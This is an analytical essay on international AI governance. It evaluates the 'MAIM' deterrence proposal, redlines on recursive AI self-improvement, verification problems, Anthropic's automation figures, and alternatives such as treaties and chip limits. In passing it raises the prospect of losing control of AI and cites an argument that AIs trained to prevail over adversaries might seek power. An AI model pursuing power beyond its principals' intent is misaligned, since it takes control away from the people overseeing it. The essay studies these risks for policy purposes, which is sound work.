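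States may not need to plead self-defence for the lower part. Corn and Jensen think that most cyber sabotage, probably including the deliberate corruption of training data, is not a use of force. Even Stuxnet is disputed. Many people argue that the worm was a use of force, but Corn and Jensen note that no state has officially said so.

Sabotage below that level can still break the rule against coercive intervention in another state's affairs. Corn and Jensen say the intended outcome matters. Corrupting data to slow a rival's research might be lawful, but corrupting it to dictate the rival's policy might be coercion.

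This is awkward for MAIM, because its purpose is to influence what a rival decides to build. A state deters rivals better by announcing which projects it will sabotage, but doing so also makes its coercive purpose plain. Rehman and colleagues had good reason to use the word "coercive", even if the coercion turns out to be justified.

International law can affect how a conflict spreads, even though great powers do not always obey it. A country whose datacenters have been bombed has suffered an armed attack, so it can claim self-defence much more easily than the country that bombed them. Its allies will also find it easier to help.

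Hendrycks and Khoja could answer that the law will change as governments come to understand superintelligence. A treaty is one way to change it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty that expressly allows "Protective Actions" against a state developing superintelligence. Its notes describe military action as a last resort after diplomacy has failed. Any force should be aimed at preventing superintelligence and end once the threat is gone.

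Those limits are stricter than MAIM's. They rule out attacks on unrelated assets and make clear to the target what would end the attacks. But a treaty gives states a much stronger legal case against a country that has signed it than against one that never agreed to it.

### The Iran analogy

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to "the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts". When they wrote this in September 2025, the comparison made sabotage look manageable. That June, Israel had attacked Iran, and American bombers then struck nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Iran fired missiles at an American base in Qatar, and a ceasefire followed within days. American officials' estimates of the delay to Iran's nuclear program ranged from a few months to about two years.

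After eight months of calm, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 over its alleged nuclear weapons programme, as the Russian state outlet Sputnik recounts in *IRGC Attacks Amazon Data Center in Bahrain in Response to US Strikes* (2026). Iran maintained that the programme was peaceful, and retaliated.

Another ceasefire collapsed in July. Nicol-Schwarz and Lim (2026), in *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*, report that President Trump declared the ceasefire "over" and that American forces then bombed Iran for ten nights in a row. By this point the stated aim was to stop Iran from attacking commercial shipping rather than from enriching uranium.

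The targets had also changed. Kartashov (2026), in *Иран нанес удар по дата-центру Amazon в Бахрейне*, an article in a Russian government newspaper, describes attacks on roads, bridges, water-treatment works and desalination plants in Iran and in countries allied with the United States. According to Iranian health ministry figures that Kartashov quotes, American bombing killed at least 50 people and injured 517 in one week. Both the newspaper and the ministry have an interest in blaming Washington, so these figures should be read with some caution.

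In September, Tangermann (2026) wrote in *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* that the war showed no signs of letting up.

#### Attacks on datacenters

Iran's strikes on Amazon and Oracle datacenters in the spring were part of this war. On 21 July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had hit Amazon in Bahrain again. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise* (2026) reports their claim to have destroyed the company's central data infrastructure there, but Nicol-Schwarz and Lim could not verify it. According to Sputnik, the Guards said they were responding to an American strike on the construction site of a nuclear power plant at Darkhovin.

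The earlier damage is better established. CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss in Bahrain* reports Amazon's cloud business confirming that Iranian strikes permanently destroyed customers' data in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. Cloud companies protect data by keeping copies in separate buildings in the same region, but the attacks damaged more than one building.

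These attacks show how retaliation can spread, though they are not examples of MAIM because Iran did not present any of them as an attempt to stop an AI project. The United States attacked a nuclear programme, and Iran responded by hitting an American company's buildings in other countries. A state that lost its AI project might likewise retaliate against whatever target it could reach.

The strikes also weaken the argument for remote datacenters. Moving a datacenter into the desert protects the people who would otherwise live nearby, but not its customers, who can be anywhere. If a company uses the same site for AI research and for banks' records, an attacker who wants only to interrupt the research will do a lot of other damage. Delaney similarly notes that AI infrastructure is so closely tied to economic and military power that an attack may look more escalatory than the attacker intended.

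#### How good is the analogy?

The war of 2026 is an imperfect test of MAIM. Iran had been in conflict with Israel and the United States for decades, and its nuclear programme was only one of the reasons. Iran also had no nuclear weapons, so American leaders could keep bombing without putting their own cities at risk. They would be much more careful with China or Russia, and that caution might keep a conflict over AI from spreading in the same way.

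But the same caution would make it harder to threaten an attack. The example Hendrycks and Khoja chose, in which a superpower attacked a much weaker state, is little evidence that a nuclear-armed country would tolerate such an attack, or that anyone would dare to launch one against it.

The earlier history of sabotage against Iran supports their argument better. Investigators discovered Stuxnet in 2010, and Corn and Jensen also mention a power failure that Israel caused at an Iranian uranium site. Neither operation led to open war. Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM only to gain time. By that standard, the campaign succeeded for many years, since Iran still had no nuclear weapon when the war began in 2026.

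Covert sabotage failed to end Iran's nuclear programme, though, so Israel and the United States moved on to bombing, which led to a regional war. That escalation took more than 15 years, with long pauses in which the two sides could negotiate. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the decisive stage of a race to superintelligence to last months or years, so governments would have to escalate much faster, with less time after each step to find out whether the warning had worked.

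## Would states know when a line had been crossed?

If the decisive stage of a race to superintelligence lasts only months, a government will have little time to work out whether a rival's project is dangerous. A redline would help by settling in advance what justifies sabotage. In his essay for MIRI, Abecassis sets three conditions for a redline to work. A state must be unable to take the unwanted action without crossing it, and the other side must be able to monitor it and communicate it clearly. He calls the lack of such a redline "the major issue with MAIM as described".

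### The small-steps problem

AI research has no event as unmistakable as a missile launch. Each new model does a little more than the last, and Wildeford and Delaney ask at which point China should object. They and Abecassis use the term "salami slicing" for reaching a forbidden goal in steps too small to justify a response. Abecassis sees the same problem in the disputes over Ukraine and Taiwan. If AI took over another 1 percent of a company's research each week, a government that had tolerated 40 percent would struggle to explain why it attacked at 41 percent.

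Dangerous abilities also arrive alongside useful ones. A developer that builds a better programming model will probably get a better AI researcher too, even if it wasn't trying to. Abecassis adds that developers can't reliably predict how good their next model will be at a task such as finding software flaws, and that they can make a finished model much more capable with further training or better tools. A foreign government will be even less certain than the developers.

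He also worries that the "breakout" distance is very short, so a state could move quickly from acceptable use to a decisive advantage. For example, an AI that writes software on its own might soon be able to write a cyberweapon that disables a nuclear arsenal.

### Is an intelligence recursion a usable redline?

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does have a redline. They say disruption "would clearly be warranted" if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were designing the next generation of AIs without people. Hendrycks had already proposed this redline on X.

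This redline is easy to communicate, because a diplomat could explain in one sentence that it does not cover research people do with AI assistance. It is also much clearer than a threshold such as "AGI", which Hendrycks and Khoja agree would be too vague.

A state might gain a dangerous lead without crossing the line. Suppose AI does a share *s* of a project's research without human help and finishes that part instantly, while people do the rest at their usual pace. The project then moves 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast as before.

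| Share of research that AI does alone | Speed compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.4 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 75% | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 95% | 20 times |

This calculation ignores the chips and time that experiments need, as well as any help AI gives people with their own share. But the tenfold speed-up that Hendrycks and colleagues use to illustrate a recursion would be possible with people still doing a tenth of the work. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, criticised Anthropic for a similar oversight in a report on the risks of its models. METR thought the company had missed that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

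### Can a redline be vague?

Hendrycks and Khoja put more weight on a different reply, that deterrence does not need a precise redline. A state can also deter its rivals by being deliberately ambiguous, or by talking to them regularly about what it would not accept. One of their examples is the US power grid, which no rival has brought down even though the threshold for American retaliation is unclear.

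A government usually gives up very little by staying well clear of that redline and leaving the power grid alone. AI companies, however, approach a vague redline in their normal work, and staying well clear of it would mean giving up profitable research. The United States would also know at once if it lost power, but a recursion could begin without any visible sign.

Hendrycks and Khoja's other example is the word "reasonable" in law. A driver has to take reasonable care, and the rule affects how people drive even though no statute lists every careless act. They contrast this with tax law, which uses few such terms and which they consider particularly fragile. Presumably they mean that precise rules are easier to get around. That is a good argument against an exact AI redline. If rivals promised to attack only fully autonomous research, a company could pay somebody to approve each new design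 and claim that it had not crossed the line.

But drivers can learn what "reasonable" means from many earlier cases, and an impartial judge hears both sides before anyone pays a penalty. A dispute over a recursion would have no such judge. The rival would decide for itself, using secret evidence, and would have to act before it was certain.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect continuing dialogue to make vague redlines clearer. One commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article suggests official talks, unofficial meetings between experts, and confidence-building measures, and says that redlines can change over time. Such talks could teach each side what the other fears, but they would be less useful for finding out what a particular datacentre was doing at a given time.

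American policy on Taiwan, which Abecassis himself uses to explain deterrence, would have been a better example for Hendrycks and Khoja. The United States is deliberately ambiguous about whether it would fight to defend the island, but its redline is clear because everyone would recognise the large-scale attack it wants to deter. A vague AI redline would leave states unsure which research might provoke an attack, and that is much more likely to cause an attack by mistake than ambiguity about the response.

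### How long would a recursion take?

Even a clear redline is useless if a rival builds a superintelligence before anyone can respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say Abecassis thinks a recursion might take only days to weeks. He gives no figure in the body of his essay, but writes that others find it plausible that a recursion could move too quickly for rivals to identify it and respond. Arnold, in AI Frontiers, quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 2014 that a fast takeoff would last "minutes, hours, or days".

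Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from a recursion to superintelligence at months to years. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a detailed forecast published three months later, mostly supports them. It simulates what happens once an AI can replace every human AI researcher, which is roughly when a recursion could begin. In some simulations superintelligence follows within months, while in others progress stalls until the developer gets more computing power.

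Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gave a 30 percent chance that superintelligence would arrive within a year of AI taking over all coding, and a 60 percent chance within three years. Those periods include the time needed to automate the rest of AI research, so the recursion itself would be shorter. The forecasters warn that many of the model's inputs are guesses. Lifland's colleague Daniel Kokotajlo trusts the model less on how fast a recursion would go than on when one might start.

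Forecasts made in 2026 put the start much earlier. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid 2028. Globaia, a website that charts data on AI, reports that by November all six of the group's forecasters expected an AI as good as the best human researchers during 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would match top experts at almost every cognitive task before 2028. Their model implies that 2027 will bring as much progress as four to five years at the old pace if each improvement speeds up the next, or as much as about two years if the recent acceleration was a single jump.

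These forecasts suggest that a recursion is more likely to take months than days, but they don't justify Hendrycks and Khoja's conclusion that rivals would have "plenty of time to disrupt". If a recursion took six months, and a rival needed two months to notice it, one to become confident and one to agree on a response, only two months would remain. By then, at ten times today's pace, the project would already have completed more than three years' worth of research.

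Hendrycks and Khoja say that if a recursion turns out to be too close to superintelligence, better transparency could help states commit to earlier redlines with wider safety margins. This fallback brings them closer to Abecassis, who also wants earlier redlines. But it depends on states being able to inspect one another's projects, and threats of sabotage may not be enough to get inspectors in.

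### Arnold's four observation problems

Arnold gives four reasons to doubt that states can watch each other well enough for MAIM to work.

#### Poor proxies

Spies can count chips and photograph datacentres, but such evidence may be a poor measure of AI progress. Arnold's example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. DeepSeek developed it with much less money and infrastructure than leading American models needed, partly by using better algorithms. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. Arnold therefore wants intelligence agencies to track algorithms, model designs and efficient ways of learning from data, along with talent and energy.

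DeepSeek-R1 shows that governments can miss an important advance, even by a company that publishes its models. But R1 was not a recursion. A recursion would probably be easier to detect from its hardware than a single clever model, since running thousands of AI researchers takes many chips. However, a datacentre running AI researchers could look much like one answering customers' questions. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this danger and want states to learn to tell dangerous projects from acceptable use. Hendrycks and Khoja do not discuss DeepSeek or say which signs a government should look for.

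#### Sudden progress

Arnold also fears that a company might make and use a breakthrough before rivals understand it. Hendrycks and Khoja's estimate of months to years is a specific answer to this fear, although they give it in response to Abecassis.

States may struggle to work out why AI progress has suddenly sped up. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* analyses such a case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which the company announced in April 2026. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research and did not share the details. Todd considers other explanations in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Anthropic might have been catching up after falling behind or used an unusually large amount of computing power, or its AI might have begun to speed up its research. Todd doubts the last explanation, but a nervous government might accept it.

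#### Scattered development

By Arnold's count, at least a dozen American companies are developing advanced AI, some of them at several sites, and a rival would have to monitor them all. Hendrycks and his co-authors had suggested that AI-assisted verification could help "in the far future" if development became less centralised. Arnold objects that these tools do not exist yet and might arrive too late. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that research since the paper has given an "early yet promising picture" of how verification could work. That research is encouraging, but it doesn't show how a government could monitor a dozen companies now.

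#### Spying that steals or provokes

Spies who find out how advanced a rival's AI is may also steal the research, which can help their own country get ahead. The rival may not believe they came only to monitor its progress. Arnold adds that states might spread false information to make their AI look less advanced than it is.

Hendrycks and Khoja do not answer this directly. They describe spying as routine, and they suggest that Russia might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' AI or stealing their best models. Theft could therefore make a country that is far behind less desperate. That is a sensible point about Russia, but in a close race between two countries, a stolen model could put the thief in the lead.

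#### Do these problems afflict any race?

Hendrycks and Khoja mainly answer Arnold by arguing that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs raise the odds of conflict in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. This argument works if states would be ready to attack even without MAIM, since measures that reduce misunderstandings could then only help.

This argument is less convincing if some states would otherwise have done nothing. Delaney's estimates imply only a 42 percent chance that China would delay American AI by six months or more through sabotage. A government that adopts MAIM has to prepare attacks, decide what would trigger them and watch for the trigger. It can therefore make mistakes that a more passive government could not.

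### False alarms and missed warnings

Arnold gives an example of each kind of mistake. In one, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is surging ahead, when it is really preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. The United States sabotages the project, and China may retaliate. In the other, American spies fail to notice a powerful new model design, and China builds a superintelligence before the United States responds.

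The more a government tries to avoid false alarms, the more likely it is to miss a real recursion, and vice versa. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it is watching 1,000 projects and 50 of them are recursions. A warning sign such as stockpiling appears in 90 percent of recursions and 20 percent of harmless projects. The government would see the sign in 45 recursions and 190 harmless projects, so only 19 percent of its alarms would be real. It could reduce false alarms by waiting for more signs, each equally reliable and independent of the others.

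| Signs the government waits for | Recursions it misses | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 19% |
| 2 | 19% | 52% |
| 3 | 27% | 83% |

A frightened government might attack without waiting for more evidence. If it rates the harm from missing a recursion at 100 and the harm from attacking a harmless project at 20, it does better to attack whenever the chance of a recursion is above 17 percent. It would therefore attack on a single sign, even though the project would turn out to be harmless about four times in five. Arnold expects each side to understand this about the other, which would increase the pressure to strike first.

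Intelligence agencies would have more than one kind of evidence, and a government could begin with a warning instead of an attack. But if a recursion lasts months, waiting for a second or third sign could use up much of the time they have to act.

### How close is AI research to the redline?

In September 2026, Anthropic published measurements that could be used to test the recursion redline. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February.

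Anthropic divided its work into 378 kinds of task and rated how much of each Claude did. It used Epoch AI's scale, which runs from 0 (no AI) to 5 (full automation). "Leading" means that Claude takes a high-level request and does most of the task, and a person approves the result. Globaia gives the monthly figures.

| Month in 2026 | Work that Claude led |
|---|---|
| March | 1% |
| April | 3% |
| May | 12% |
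| June | 14% |
| July | 22% |
| August | 26% |

Anthropic had not crossed the line as Hendrycks and Khoja define it, because no part of the work was fully automated. This is a point in favour of their redline, which separates even very heavy use of AI from a recursion. But Hendrycks's example also mentions a fleet of thousands of AIs, and Anthropic already had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at once on its most-used internal platform. The number of AIs would therefore no longer help a rival recognise a recursion, and the rival would have to judge by how much of the work people were still doing.

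According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, when it led only 12 percent of the research and development. A foreign analyst who saw only the code figure might think a recursion was close.

#### At what percentage should a rival act?

No percentage clearly marks the line. A rival that had attacked at 26 percent would have punished a company for supervised research that the proposed redline allows, but if it waited for 100 percent, the company might already be several times as fast as its competitors.

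The share that Claude led rose by an average of five percentage points a month between March and August. If that continued, it would pass 50 percent in January 2027 and 90 percent around September. Nobody knows whether it will, but the figures illustrate the small-steps problem, because it is hard to imagine a government risking war over even the largest monthly increase, which was from 3 to 12 percent.

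A rival that wanted to prevent a tenfold speed-up would have to draw its line well short of full automation. In the simplified calculation above, the project is already four times as fast when AI does three-quarters of the work alone. But the published percentage doesn't translate directly into a speed, because work that Claude leads still needs a person's approval, and Claude also helps with work that people lead. A rival might therefore do better to watch the speed itself.

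#### How would it know?

Speed is difficult to measure even from inside the company. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the best guess of researchers with access to internal data and staff was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI, again with substantial uncertainty. They also found that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations.

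Experts with good access can also disagree about whether a company has crossed a line it drew for itself. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

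The 26 percent figure has similar problems. Anthropic used Claude to produce the ratings and compared them with ratings by its staff. Claude's ratings matched the staff's exactly 59 percent of the time and were within one level 97 percent of the time. Two staff members rating the same task chose the same level only 35 percent of the time. The ratings are good enough to show a rapid rise, but they would be a poor basis for deciding that 49 percent was acceptable and 51 percent was not.

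Foreign spies might steal the documents that METR could not publish, which would give them an advantage over the public. Security at AI companies was lax enough in 2025 to make such theft plausible. But the spies would still have to interpret evidence that had left researchers at both METR and Anthropic uncertain, and do the same at every other company that might start a recursion.

Anthropic could make this easier by publishing more, and it plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access to its internal data. But if a published percentage could provoke sabotage, a company would have a strong reason to keep it low or stop publishing it. Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A rival government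 would need some of the same information to be confident that no recursion was under way.

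## Are the alternatives worse?

Hendrycks and Khoja could accept most of these difficulties with redlines and still call deterrence "our best option". A strategy with serious faults may still be better than the alternatives, so their claim depends on what those are and how badly each would turn out.

### The three strategies the paper rejects

Hendrycks and colleagues reject three alternatives in about a page. One is a hands-off strategy, in which the US government would not restrict AI developers, chip sales or the publication of model weights. Its supporters think AI helps defenders more than attackers. Hendrycks and colleagues disagree, because operators of power grids and water plants often leave faulty software unrepaired for years, and an engineered virus could spread long before anyone developed a cure. They may well be right, but rejecting the hands-off strategy does little to support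 MAIM, because MAIM's critics at RAND, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and MIRI do not propose removing all restrictions either.

Under a voluntary moratorium, the great powers would stop developing AI, either immediately or when tests revealed a hazardous ability such as hacking. Hendrycks and colleagues object that militaries want these abilities. They add that a treaty without verification would be "toothless", because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They also argue that some states would break the treaty unless threatened with force.

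The monopoly strategy puts a single project in charge of the most advanced AI. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has suggested a Manhattan Project for this purpose. Hendrycks and colleagues picture a compound in the American desert, filled with chips requisitioned by the government and staffed by researchers, many of them Chinese nationals. China could watch the compound by satellite and would not wait to find out whether the United States would dominate China or lose control of the AI. Hendrycks and colleagues expect such a project would typically end in extreme escalation.

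They also mention an international version, a "CERN for AI" named after the European physics laboratory. It resembles the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. They set it aside in a sentence because policymakers have shown less interest in it. That suggests it is unlikely to happen, but doesn't show that it would be worse.

The case against a monopoly relies on MAIM's forecast that rivals would attack a project seeking one. If China would probably not attack, as Wildeford and Delaney suspect, the desert project is in less danger from rivals, though it could still lose control of its AI.

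The case against a moratorium has a different weakness, which is that MAIM also needs verification in its more stable forms. Inspectors who could tell whether a datacenter was running a recursion could also check whether a country was obeying a moratorium. The remaining difference is the threat of force, which a moratorium can also include. Abecassis begins his essay for MIRI with a 2023 proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, for an international moratorium whose members would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". The paper's list leaves out a moratorium with both verification and enforcement, which is a much stronger alternative to MAIM than a voluntary one.

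### Is MAIM to blame, or the race?

Hendrycks and Khoja write that complaints about MAIM "are often complaints about ASI races in general". They give this answer to Arnold and to Rehman and colleagues' worry about attacks based on poor intelligence.

Hendrycks and Khoja are partly right, because two dangers that a critic might blame on MAIM could arise without it. A race is dangerous even without sabotage, because developers in a hurry take less care. It would also worsen tensions between the United States and China and, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war. States might also sabotage each other without agreed rules, which Hendrycks and Khoja call "unstructured preemption".

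But following the paper's advice could create further danger, and the reply works only if the added danger is small. Hendrycks and colleagues advise states to expand their arsenal of cyberattacks on AI projects so that they can avoid using missiles. A government with more ways to disable a rival's project might use them on weaker evidence. The paper also recommends security that keeps out well-financed terrorists but not the most capable states, which makes an attack by those states more tempting. And it calls for making each side's readiness to attack common knowledge, so a leader who has made a public threat may feel obliged to carry it out.

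Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that one in five serious acts of sabotage leads to war when there are no rules, and that MAIM's escalation ladder and other measures reduce this to one in ten. The advice would then lower the risk of war as long as it made sabotage less than twice as likely.

| Chance of serious sabotage without the advice | Resulting chance of war | The advice raises this if the chance of sabotage passes |
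|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 20% |
| 42% (implied by Delaney's estimates) | 8.4% | 84% |
| 90% | 18% | It cannot raise it |

The case for the advice is therefore strongest if states would sabotage each other anyway. The advice could also make sabotage less likely, as Hendrycks and Khoja hope, because a state that believes the threat may never start a dangerous project.

To show that the added danger is small, Hendrycks and Khoja list stabilising measures and claim that escalation is "unavoidable" if states are rational and do not cooperate. The measures are sensible, but Hendrycks and Khoja do not estimate how much any of them would reduce the risk or consider whether some might encourage attacks. The claim about escalation is too strong. America decided not to attack China's nuclear programme in the 1960s, and there is little reason to call that decision irrational.

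In the original paper, Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they advocate attacking other countries' AI facilities. They compare themselves to analysts who described mutual assured destruction without wanting a nuclear war. This is a fair account of their intentions, but it leaves open what would happen if governments took the advice and prepared the attacks.

*Against racing to AGI*, an outside comparison by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, is more cautious about deterrence than "our best option". They argue that racing is a mistake and that deterrence deserves serious study, but they cannot determine whether deterrence or a race is more likely to cause nuclear escalation. They are also unsure how deterrence would affect the risk of losing control of AI. It would give researchers more time to make AI safe, but states in a standoff might train their AIs to prevail over a powerful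 adversary, which could encourage the AIs to seek power.

Blaming the race also does not address Abecassis's doubt that sabotage would stop it. If sabotage only slowed two countries down, they would face the dangers of repeated sabotage as well as those of the race.

### From deterrence to agreement

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence is an "organic pathway toward cooperation". Rivals will not agree to stop a dangerous kind of research unless they can detect cheating and keep it from succeeding. Under MAIM, they can already do both to some extent through spying and sabotage. The threat of sabotage then gives them a reason to accept inspections, which gradually replace spying. Hendrycks and Khoja think states will not hurry to build verification tools without this pressure.

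Hendrycks and colleagues include "joint off-switches" among the measures that could make the arrangement more stable. They do not want the standoff to last for decades. They hope AI will make countries richer and improve relations between them until the great powers can supervise a slow recursion together and share the benefits. They also want governments to accept far less danger than racing states might. Their model is the physicist Arthur Compton, who set a limit of three in a million for the chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

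MAIM's supporters therefore want much the same outcome as people who favour a treaty, but the two groups disagree about whether states should threaten sabotage to achieve it.

Hendrycks and Khoja are right that an agreement needs detection and enforcement. Delaney likewise thinks that each side will be tempted to break out first if it isn't confident that the other is complying. But enforcement can take other forms. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point, but they admit there are few concrete proposals for anything strong enough.

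#### Would threats bring inspectors in or keep them out?

The original paper says the threat of sabotage gives a state leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state cannot convincingly threaten to punish a rival for crossing a line unless it can see whether the rival has crossed it, and for that it needs the inspections. The state could instead threaten things it can see, such as ordinary datacenters or targets unrelated to AI, but governments have good reasons to resist blackmail. Abecassis adds that inspections won by coercion would need very close scrutiny before anyone could trust them.

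Spying gives states a partial way out of this circle, because a government can threaten any project that looks suspicious until the owner proves it harmless. The owner's willingness to do so depends on whether inspections reduce the risk of attack enough to justify the secrets they reveal. Suppose a country has a harmless project worth 100 and expects a 20 percent chance that a nervous rival will destroy it by mistake. Admitting inspectors would reveal secrets worth 10 but lower that chance to 5 percent, so the country would gain 5 on average. If the inspectors' findings also helped the rival plan an attack, so that the chance fell only to 15 percent, the country would lose 5 on average and do better to refuse.

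Hendrycks and colleagues propose a way to make openness less risky. An AI could examine a datacenter's code and commands on site and report only whether the facility was creating destabilising models, whereas a human inspector might learn or leak the facility's secrets. They describe the idea as speculative. Both countries would have to trust that nobody had tampered with the AI.

The nuclear record gives some support to each side. In 1979 NATO decided to station new nuclear missiles in Europe and offered to negotiate about them. The Soviet Union walked out of the talks when the missiles began to arrive in 1983, but in 1987 it and the United States agreed to destroy all their missiles of this kind and admit each other's inspectors. Pressure probably helped, though so did a new Soviet leader. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*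 reports that Anthropic pointed to agreements on such missiles as a loose model for slowing AI.

After Israel bombed its reactor in 1981, Iraq instead began a larger nuclear weapons programme in secret. Inspectors learned its full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. Iran accepted strict inspections in 2015 in return for relief from sanctions, after years of sabotage and threats. But in July 2025, weeks after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites, it suspended cooperation with the UN's inspectors.

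These few cases suggest that threats can help to win inspections when the other side also has something to gain, and that attacks tend to encourage secrecy. The second finding is awkward for Hendrycks and Khoja, who want small attacks to serve as warnings, because a warning that drives a project into hiding makes the next inspection less likely.

### Limiting chips instead

The earlier redlines that Abecassis prefers, on chip manufacturing or concentrated computing power, would be easier to monitor than a change in who does a company's research. They would also stop AI well short of superintelligence, so states would have more time to respond to a violation.

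Hendrycks and colleagues describe many of the necessary tools themselves. Chips could report their location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, connect only to an approved list of other chips, or block unauthorised model training. The paper presents these features mainly as ways to keep chips from smugglers and terrorists, but adds that they could help prevent increases in computing power "outside of established agreements".

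The main drawback of early limits, which Abecassis acknowledges, is that they would delay many of AI's benefits. Hendrycks and colleagues want to stabilise progress without halting it, so the two sides disagree partly about how much useful AI to give up for a wider margin of safety. Abecassis would still use threats to enforce his limits, which makes his proposal closer to a stricter form of deterrence than to an alternative.

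Limits on chips would also need regular revision. If better algorithms halved the number of chips needed for a dangerous AI every year, a limit set at a tenth of the dangerous number would last only about three years and four months. The United States and China would also dispute what limits were fair. Freezing both at their present levels would preserve America's large lead in computing power, while an equal limit would require the United States to give up far more than China.

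### Do states need threats to cooperate?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual reasons for racing are also reasons not to race. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states care most about survival, a race makes war between great powers more likely. It also raises the chance of losing control of AI and threatens liberal democracy. They conclude that states face a "trust dilemma" and that cooperation is achievable.

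In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each would rather hold back if it could be sure the other would too. Reassurance can solve a trust dilemma, but solving a prisoner's dilemma requires some penalty for racing.

*Against racing to AGI* starts from a prisoner's dilemma and adjusts the payoffs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the value of a mutual race because it is so dangerous, and the value of racing alone because even the winner might not gain a decisive advantage. They use the numbers only to rank the outcomes.

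| What the states do | Payoffs as supporters of racing see them | Adjusted payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 each | 3 each |
| Only one races | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | 1 each |

After these adjustments, a state does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back, and it does better by racing if its rival races. Restraint can be the better choice only if racing alone is worth less than 3. If it were worth 2, a state would do better to hold back whenever it thought its rival was more than 50 percent likely to do the same.

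Either fear of losing control of the AI or fear of sabotage could lower the payoff that far. Verification would make each state more confident that its rival was holding back. The table therefore allows for cooperation without MAIM, but it also shows how a threat could help. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that one state's decision to race can persuade the other to start, an effect that fixed payoffs leave out.

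Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) go further in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, arguing that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. This contradicts the original paper's view that armed forces would never accept one. The two sides are not entirely separate, though, as Katzke contributed to the draft of *Superintelligence Strategy* and is thanked in its acknowledgements.

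### Which outcome would be worst?

People who agree on all the probabilities might still rank the strategies differently. Delaney compares three outcomes to show why. In one, MAIM leads to a nuclear war. In another, it succeeds, and the United States and China negotiate a long joint slowdown. In the third, China does not interfere and the United States races to superintelligence alone.

The value of the second and third outcomes depends partly on the chance of solving alignment, which means making AI reliably do what people intend. It also depends on the future that follows, which China would share in one case and the United States would dominate in the other.

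Suppose an American reader scores a future dominated by the United States at 100, a shared future at 80, a nuclear war at 20, and a loss of control of AI at 0. The first two scores assume AI stays under control. The reader also thinks a slowdown would raise the chance of solving alignment from 50 to 80 percent. The expected score is then 50 for a race and 64 for a successful MAIM. The table shows how much risk of nuclear war this reader would accept for MAIM, and how that changes as one belief changes at a time.

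| The reader's beliefs | MAIM is better than a race if the chance of nuclear war is below |
|---|---|
| As above | 32% |
| A nuclear war scores −100 | 9% |
| A race has only a 30 percent chance of solving alignment | 77% |
| A shared future scores 100 | 50% |
| A shared future scores 60 | MAIM is never better |

A Chinese official would rate an American-dominated future much lower and might accept a much higher risk of war to prevent it. The phrase "our best option" therefore doesn't specify whose best option it is. Hendrycks and Khoja judge strategies mainly by stability, which appeals to anyone who fears war or a loss of control. But someone who most fears sharing the future with the Chinese government could accept their whole analysis and still prefer to race.

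Delaney admits that three outcomes are not enough to test the claim, which would require a comparison with every other serious strategy. The most important strategy left out is a treaty reached without threats of sabotage. If MAIM carries a 10 percent risk of nuclear war and otherwise succeeds, it scores about 60 under the original beliefs. Trying for a treaty, and racing if the talks fail, would score higher if the treaty had more than about a 69 percent chance of success.

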